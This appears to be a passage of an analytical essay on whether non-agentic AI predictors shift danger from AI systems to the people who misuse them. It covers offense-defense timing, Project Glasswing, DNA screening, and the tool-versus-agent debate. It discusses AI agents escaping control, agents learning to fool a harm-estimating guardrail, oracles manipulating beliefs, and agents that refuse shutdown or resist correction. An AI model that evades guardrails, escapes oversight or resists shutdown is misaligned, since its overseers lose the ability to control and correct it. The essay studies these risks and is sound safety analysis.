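exposure = (10/s + 30) − 60/s = 30 − 50/s

A negative result means that the defender finishes first. The defender loses this lead once thinking is about 1.7 times faster. Speedups beyond tenfold change little, because the exposure can never exceed the 30 days of installation.

The result also depends on who gets the predictor first:

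| Who has the predictor | Attack ready | Defense ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Day 60 | Day 40 | Defender 20 days early |
| Both from the start | Day 6 | Day 31 | 25 days of exposure |
| Only the defender | Day 60 | Day 31 | Defender 29 days early |
| Only the attacker | Day 6 | Day 40 | 34 days of exposure |
| Defender from the start, attacker from day 28 | Day 31 | Day 31 | About level |

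In the last row, the defender needs a head start of 28 days, slightly more than the 25 days of exposure, because the attacker can plan at ordinary speed while waiting.

Faster installation also helps. If it took 15 days instead of 30, the exposure when both sides have the predictor would fall from 25 days to 10. Physical work slows attackers too. If the attack also needed 40 days to obtain and prepare materials, it would take 46 days with a predictor, and the defender would again finish first, by 15 days, even with a 30-day installation.

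The example favors the defender by assuming that she knows which attack to prepare for and starts on the same day as the attacker.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs et al., 2022) proposes deliberately giving defenders this kind of lead. Governments and funders would delay technologies that increase a risk and speed up those that reduce it, including defenses and safer substitutes. The paper cites the promotion of low-emission technologies to limit climate change as a precedent. A funder worried about poisoned reservoirs might pay for better filters before anyone releases a predictor that is good at toxicology.

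Differential technology development assumes that people can foresee a technology's effects and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. In the original abstract of *Differential technology development* (2022), they add that the approach may still be useful late in a harmful technology's spread. A general predictor is a difficult case because the same system could help design both a poison and a filter against it. Nobody can build a general predictor that helps only defenders, but its custodian can choose who uses it first, and a funder can pay in advance for the slow work of installing defenses.

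A head start may not be enough if the attack is easy and no good defense exists. In *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) considers the possibility that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated by default. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. By default, he means that the world has limited ability to police individuals or to solve global problems together, and that at least a few people would cause mass destruction if they could.

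If a technology let any of a million people cause such a disaster, and each had an independent one-in-a-million chance per year of doing it, the chance of at least one disaster within a year would be 63%. If only 1,000 people had the ability, the chance would be 0.1%.

Bostrom concludes that stabilising a "vulnerable world", in which some technology would devastate civilization by default, would require much stronger preventive policing and global governance. The argument depends on such a technology being within reach and on ordinary defenses failing to stop it. His remedy could also be dangerous, because a government could use mass surveillance to monitor its critics, and a predictor would help it do so.

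Tabarrok (2023) is more optimistic, arguing in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* that new technologies have rarely shifted the balance much, and pointing out that deaths in conflict show no clear long-run trend. A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance, since they also depend on how often people choose to attack. Nuclear weapons made it much easier to destroy a city, but no country has used one in war since 1945, so the death toll hardly reflects the change.

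### A head start in cybersecurity

Anthropic has tried giving defenders a head start. In April 2026, it announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to find and fix flaws in important software. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy analysis, calls this differential access.

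In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations, including water and power suppliers, and predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Mythos Preview can act as an agent, so the project is better evidence about head starts than about non-agentic predictors.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

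Repairs to open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, were slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. A fix took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Businesses using a weaker public model fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they could repair their own code without waiting for volunteers. As in the timing example, finding flaws had become faster than fixing them.

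The open-source backlog then grew. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger by 2 November, 217 of them marked as fixed. In the previous two months, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

These figures make the repairs look worse than they were. Most of the findings were unverified, since Anthropic had confirmed only about 5,500 flaws from its open-source scanning by October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed, which suggests the ledger misses some repairs. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can see only the open-source part of the project. The ledger omits any repair that Microsoft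 or Cisco quietly makes to its own software.

Anthropic reports that its partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, but nobody outside can check how many the partners have fixed. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained about this lack of detail in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). Anthropic replies that publishing details before users have installed a fix would put them at risk. Both points are reasonable, but without those details the public cannot yet tell how well the head start worked.

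Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 flaws. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The number could also be low because defenders fixed the flaws first, or because most flaws are of little use to attackers, whoever finds them.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes the skill of finding flaws from that of writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. On a combined index of about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

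The gain in finding flaws is less clear. In May, the number of serious flaws reported by 21 major organisations was 262% above its 2025 level, but spending on the search had also risen sharply, including up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic. In curl, heavily checked open-source software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's advantage is more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws are serious.

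The clearest improvement was therefore in the skill that attackers need most. Defenders can also use it, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and saves maintainers from investigating a false alarm. But safeguards may keep defenders from using it. The Hacker News describes a test of 50 simulated hacking tasks in which Anthropic's safeguards blocked 46 for users with the basic level of vetted access. Users approved for authorised attacks completed 34, as many as with no safeguards. An attacker with a stolen model has no safeguards to get past, so the model can be more useful to him than to a defender with only basic access.

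### Designing and stopping a biological attack

A biological attack usually needs more physical work than a cyberattack, which gives defenders time. The trials of novices in laboratories suggest that this work still stops most untrained people. But many of the defenses are slow too:

| Defense | What a predictor could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Recognising a disguised dangerous sequence | Getting every supplier to screen |
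| Detecting an outbreak | Judging whether an unfamiliar virus is dangerous | Collecting and sequencing samples |
| Vaccination | Choosing a vaccine design | Trials, manufacture and delivery |

Vaccines show that faster design may not help defenders much. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised it 11 months later. A predictor that designed the vaccine in a minute would have saved two days. It could save more time by identifying candidates that would fail in trials, but regulators would need a lot of evidence before letting its predictions replace a trial.

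Delays also do more harm when a disease spreads. If cases double every five days, they would increase 32-fold over the 25 days of exposure in the timing example.

DNA screening is much faster to improve. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a requested sequence resembles a known toxin or part of a dangerous pathogen. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues used AI protein-design tools to rewrite the sequences of harmful proteins while trying to preserve their function. The screening software missed many of the new versions.

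Before publishing, the researchers worked with the programs' developers on a repair. The repaired programs caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The team did not make the proteins, so the study does not establish how many of the missed designs would have been harmful.

Defenders did well here because the people who found the weakness told them first, and because suppliers could install the repair as a software update. With a better predictor, screeners could predict what an unfamiliar sequence would do instead of checking what it resembles. An attacker could make the same prediction about his own design, but he would not know exactly what the screener checks without a copy of the screener's software. Screening also stops only orders placed with suppliers that use it.

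Better predictors are more likely to eventually favour defense in biology if defenders can cover every route of attack, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. Defenders probably cannot do this by making a separate vaccine for each possible pathogen, because there are too many. Good masks and cleaner indoor air could come closer to full coverage, since they work against many airborne diseases, including ones nobody has identified. If these are in place before an outbreak, defenders also don't have to spend time devising them during it.

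### Whether defense needs a superintelligent agent

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest that humanity may eventually need an agent for its own protection. Hostile actors could turn a non-agentic AI into a dangerous agent, or a country could use an uncontrolled superintelligence as a threat, and defenders may then need a superintelligent agent too. This is one reason Bengio and colleagues propose using the Scientist AI to study whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible.

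The argument assumes that people using a predictor could not respond well enough by themselves, and speed is one reason to think so. If a hostile agent changed its method of attack every ten minutes and a person needed an hour to approve each response, the agent would have changed methods six times before the first response began.

But a fast response does not always require a superintelligent agent. The engineer could install a valve that closes automatically when the Predictor puts the chance of contamination above 5%. The valve and its program are technically an agent, but one that can only close the valve. *AI Safety* gives a more ambitious example: a scaffold proposes a software patch, and the Predictor estimates the patch's benefits and harms before anyone deploys it.

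A superintelligent agent would also do little to shorten some of the delays described above. It could write patches for overworked maintainers, but it could not make a vaccine trial with human volunteers finish in a day. The case for such an agent is strongest where the attack and the response both happen in software and the attack is too new for any list of approved responses to cover.

Even if the argument is right, it supports developing the predictor first and building a defensive agent only if there is good evidence that the agent would be safe. It does not justify building superintelligent agents now. This approach is compatible with staying non-agentic for now, but not with a permanent ban on superintelligent agents. The argument does weaken the claim that predictors avoid the dangers of agents, because one of the two threats in the argument starts with somebody converting a predictor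 into an agent. The other threat would exist without predictors, since companies are already building agents.

Whether to build a defensive agent would depend on how likely it was to escape control itself. Suppose that without one, a hostile agent has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a defensive agent would prevent 80% of such catastrophes. Building the defensive agent would cut the total risk to about 3% if it had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe of its own, but would raise the total to about 12% if that chance were 10%. It would reduce the total risk only if that chance were below about 8%.

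Nobody knows the real numbers, and the July 2026 theorem from Bengio and colleagues does not cover agents built around the Predictor.

Rivalry between governments could also undo the benefit. A superintelligent agent that can disable a hostile system can probably disable a rival's power grid, so other countries would have reason to fear it whatever its owner intended. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that states feel more threatened and are more inclined to attack first when offense has the advantage. If two governments each build a defensive agent in secret, each may cut short its safety tests to avoid falling behind. Joint control of a single agent would reduce that pressure, but the governments would first have to agree on who could give it orders.

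## Does removing goals remove the danger or move it?

The poisoner, the campaign manager and the director all misuse a predictor that works exactly as its designers intended. Their cases suggest that taking the goals out of an AI system only moves the danger to the people around it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Useful predictions give power to whoever acts on them.
2. Some people with access will want to do harm, or to win at others' expense.
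3. Adding a goal from outside is cheap.
4. Competition rewards those who add one.
5. So the danger passes from the system to its operators.

The claim that removing an AI's goals moves the danger could mean only that some danger remains from people misusing the system, which Bengio accepts. It could also mean that the world ends up with as much danger as before. The premises cannot establish this stronger claim by themselves, because none of them includes an estimate of the danger from the AI's goals or the danger from misuse.

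### The tool AI debate

Versions of this argument predate the Scientist AI. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied how to give a superintelligence good values. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he complained that it neglected a safer option, tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to follow or ignore.

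Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs with two instructions each. Both first calculate which action would most increase some quantity, such as the chance of arriving on time. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while an agent carries out the action. He expected that programmers could usually choose the summary, and saw no reason for such a tool to deceive anyone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, replied that this description hides most of the difficulty. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that should cure cancer, people may be unable to check the prediction and have to trust it. If the designers respond by rewarding explanations that people find clear, they give the tool an incentive to influence what people believe. Yudkowsky also denied that most software only gives advice, noting that a car changes its fuel mix without the driver's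 approval.

LawZero's design answers part of this objection, because training never rewards the Predictor for convincing anyone. But someone who follows a plan he cannot check must still take it on trust, and so has given up the decision, even if no program acted for him.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compares oracles, which answer questions, with genies, which carry out commands, and sovereigns, which pursue open-ended goals. Gwern Branwen summarises Bostrom's worries about oracles in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. One is that an oracle might change the world to make its questions easier to answer. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in April 2026, Bengio said that this danger comes from rewarding an oracle for its future accuracy, and that his design avoids it by fitting only past data. Bostrom also warns that people can misuse even a safe oracle, and no change to the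 training can remove that risk.

### Who gains from a prediction

The first premise is strong, but how much power a prediction gives depends on whether the person who receives it can act on it. A weapon builder who cannot get past one practical step gains little from better theory about the other steps.

The value of a prediction also depends on who else has it. Branwen points out that when many drivers follow the same app, their choices change the traffic and can make it worse for everyone. A shortcut is most useful to a driver when no one else knows about it. Similarly, a forecast of how a regulator will vote is worth more to a company whose rivals can't get one. The premise is therefore strongest for a custodian that keeps the predictor to itself.

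The second premise hardly needs defending for a service with many users. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider it plausible, if not overwhelmingly likely, that some users of any widely available AI will have bad purposes. Bengio and colleagues (2025) describe operators who might release a self-preserving agent because they misjudge the risk, think the profit is worth it, or want AI to replace humanity.

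A custodian could weaken the second premise by admitting only a few carefully chosen users, but they would then have the exclusive access that makes the first premise strong.

### How cheap it is to add a goal

Karnofsky's two instructions show why the third premise is plausible. His tool and his agent have the same first line, so if one programmer can make the system safe by changing "execute" to "summarise", another can change it back. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he plans such a conversion himself, with a planning loop that has a safety goal as well as the user's goal.

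An agent can result even if nobody sets out to build one. *Tools want to become agents* describes a tool that looks for the best plan within its controller's resources. The tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to run it as an agent. According to *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a request for a cancer cure could similarly produce a plan that includes building an agent to find one. The Predictor only rates statements, so a person or a program would first have to suggest such a plan. But if that plan got the highest rating, anyone who always follows the Predictor's ratings would build the agent.

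On the LessWrong forum, a critic of the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues objected that it separates agents from non-agents too sharply. The critic argued that a program that rates chess moves becomes a player as soon as someone treats its outputs as moves. A defender replied that the distinction depends on how training selects outputs. Training that rewards a system for a company's share price over several years selects outputs that push the world in a certain direction, while an oracle's training selects answers for their truth, whatever people do with them. The defender added that people can still build an agent around the oracle but can also decide not to. The critic was less sure that they can avoid it, because any regular path from the answers to the world might create an agent by accident.

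The defender describes the machine more accurately, but the critic's doubt is about the people using it, and misuse depends on them. Anyone who controls the scaffold can add a goal with one line of code. The other things an agent needs, such as good suggestions, money and the skill to finish long tasks, are harder to supply.

### How strongly competition favours agents

Branwen supports the fourth premise with the economic argument that people want results more than advice. A driver would rather be at her destination than have excellent directions to it. YouTube, for example, switched from a system that predicted the next video someone would watch to one that learned from rewards which videos to recommend. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, likewise says that AI companies make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it.

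Speed adds to the pressure. If people account for a fixed share of the time a process takes, then

largest possible speedup = 1 / (share of time that people take)

When a human check takes half the time of each trade, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed, so a trading firm has a strong reason to drop the check. People may also stop adding anything useful. Branwen describes chess contests in which humans teamed up with programs, and by about 2007 teams increasingly won because the humans on the other side had made mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

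By the same formula, removing human review saves little time in a laboratory. If an experiment takes three weeks and a chemist spends an hour reviewing the predictor's suggestion, removing her review saves about 0.2% of the time. Competitive pressure to use agents is therefore likely to be strongest in trading, cyberattacks and war, and weaker in the slow experimental sciences.

Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can do anything a tool can by answering questions and taking no other action, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help. An agent can also choose which data to learn from and which experiments to run, but some of these choices require no goal in the wider world. For example, Bengio's proposed network for suggesting experiments is trained only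 to find informative ones.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* goes further, arguing that correlations alone cannot reveal what causes what, so a system that never acts must rely on assumptions, and that a laboratory that forbids its AI to explore will fall behind. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before effects. Bengio answers in the 80,000 Hours interview that the Predictor can learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next. He expects it to be more capable than current models because causal theories should work better in unfamiliar conditions. LawZero has not trained a system large enough to test this.

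This part of the critics' case weakens their first premise. If predictors are less intelligent than agents, a weapon builder would do better to use an agent, and the predictor would shift little danger to him. If predictors are just as intelligent, they give him plenty of power, but then only the economic argument explains why competition would favour agents. The two premises fit together best if a predictor is as intelligent as the agents on sale but buyers don't want to spend time checking its answers.

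LawZero plans to respond to the pressure by building an agent itself. The interview describes a later version of the Scientist AI in which one neural network both proposes actions and estimates their harm. An agent trained separately from the harm estimator, which serves as the guardrail, could learn to find proposals that the guardrail wrongly approves. Training both functions together could keep the proposals away from cases where the harm estimate is unreliable. A company that could buy such an agent would have less reason to carelessly convert a predictor into one. A malicious operator could still train his own agent to defeat the guardrail, and Bengio calls that completely adversarial case "hopeless".

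### Whether human culprits are easier to stop

A defender of the Scientist AI can accept all four premises and still argue that moving the danger from the AI to its human users achieves something. The poisoner can be identified, arrested and imprisoned, unlike an AI system that has copied itself onto other people's computers.

Karnofsky made this argument in 2012, when people told him that rival teams would rush to build agents to gain power. He answered that a programmer that reckless would not use a theory of safe values either. He thought the remedy was security to keep people from launching unsafe agents.

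Deterrence can fail, however, when a predictor makes an attack more attractive. Suppose someone attacks whenever

chance of success × gain > chance of being caught × penalty

and he values success at 100 points and dreads prison at 60. These numbers are invented. With a 10% chance of success and a 50% chance of being caught, he compares 10 with 30 and stays at home. If a predictor raises his chance of success to 40%, he compares 40 with 30 and goes ahead. If he knows that the custodian logs his questions and that this raises the chance of being caught to 80%, the comparison is 40 against 48, and he stays at home again. A thief running a stolen copy leaves no log, so nothing offsets his better odds.

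Some people cannot be deterred. An attacker who expects to die does not fear prison, and a head of government may control the police and the courts. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an AI-enabled dictatorship would be much harder to remove than those of the twentieth century, because it could use AI to watch its opponents and shape public opinion. He now thinks such a concentration of power is probably more likely than loss of control. He says his view changed because he sees a way to prevent unintended loss of control, which would reduce that risk without increasing the risk of dictatorship. His ranking is therefore no evidence that a predictor makes dictatorship more likely.

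The defenders' other points also hold within limits. A custodian can cut off a user it catches misusing the predictor, which nobody can do to an agent that has escaped, but it cannot take back the answers the user already has.

An honest predictor could also help regulators watch for danger. Bengio calls letting an untrusted AI design the next generation the most dangerous bet of all. When regulators ask an agent whether its successor is safe, a hidden goal may shape the answer. An honest predictor could estimate the chance that the new system has a hidden flaw, and regulators could compare its past estimates with what happened. These estimates are useful only if regulators have access to the predictor and the power to act on what they learn.

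### An agent that might refuse

The Predictor would answer whatever the director asked, but an agent with good values might refuse him. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that reducing an AI's agency lowers the risk of misalignment but raises the risk of misuse. They suggest that a more agentic system might, for example, resist the trick questions that get past today's safeguards.

Whether an agent would refuse depends on whose goals it shares. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this group the alignment target. An agent aligned with everyone whose interests matter morally would have reason to refuse the director, but one aligned only with him would help him against everyone else. It would be no more likely to refuse than a predictor, and it would take more initiative.

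Alignment can also be static or dynamic. A statically aligned agent's goals match its target's at one moment and then stay fixed, while a dynamically aligned agent's goals change with the target's. If the director was honest when the agent was built and later became corrupt, a statically aligned agent might refuse him, while a dynamically aligned one would adopt his corrupt goals. But a statically aligned agent could also resist a director who wanted to correct a mistake in its original goals.

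Anyone who can retrain the agent can undo its refusals, so they protect mostly against users, and against operators who cannot retrain it.

Relying on refusals also means trusting that the agent's values are good. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% if someone launched a superintelligent agent with supposedly friendly values, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and qualified people had checked the supporting argument. Yudkowsky asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that all of them would miss something. Karnofsky admitted he had no tight argument for the figure. His doubt is still reasonable, because an agent able to refuse bad orders can also refuse to shut down.

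### Compared with what?

Whether a predictor increases the total danger depends on what the world would be like without it. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps opinions about AI risk, describes a related dispute. Eight of the speakers it covers think the danger comes from human misuse, not autonomous AI. Others also worry about misuse but expect it to add to the danger from autonomous systems. Either could be true of a predictor: misuse could be the remaining danger if it replaces agents, or an additional one if it is sold alongside them.

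The table gives invented chances of a catastrophe over some fixed period. If the two risks are independent,

chance of either = 1 − (1 − chance of loss of control) × (1 − chance of misuse)

| World (all figures invented) | Loss of control | Misuse | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Agents on sale, no predictor | 10% | 5% | 14.5% |
| Agents on sale, predictor added | 8% | 8% | 15.4% |
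| Predictor replaces agents | 1% | 8% | 8.9% |
| Predictor replaces agents, with weak access rules | 1% | 15% | 15.9% |

Every other row is worse than the world without advanced AI, so the critics are right that a predictor creates danger. In a world full of agents, however, replacing them with a predictor would cut the total risk from 14.5% to 8.9%, even though misuse would increase. Misuse could rise from 5% to about 13.6% before the replacement did more harm than good.

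These totals treat both kinds of catastrophe as equally bad and ignore the overlap between them. For example, a case where a malicious operator builds an agent around the predictor and then loses control of it falls into both categories.

AI agents are already on sale in 2026. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which draws on 177,000 software tools made for agents, warns that the risk of misuse grows as agents become more autonomous and gain more ways to act. Someone who wants an agent for a bad purpose doesn't need to turn a predictor into one, so the third premise matters less than it would if there were no agents. But a predictor could add accuracy. If Bengio is right that it will be more capable than current models, it will also be more useful to people who misuse it.

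Predictors are unlikely to replace agents soon, because companies that sell agents would have to give up a profitable product. LawZero's first step is to add a guardrail to existing agents, which is closest to the third row. There, the guardrail cuts the risk of losing control by only two percentage points, so the misuse risk could rise to about 7.1% before the total risk increased. If the guardrail halved the risk of losing control to 5%, the misuse risk could rise to 10%.

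But misuse need not rise that much, because a guardrail does not have to answer users' scientific questions. A company could let the Predictor approve or block an agent's actions without showing users the probabilities. Neither the poisoner nor the engineer could then ask it about the reservoir. With loss of control at 8% and misuse still at 5%, the total would fall to 12.6%.
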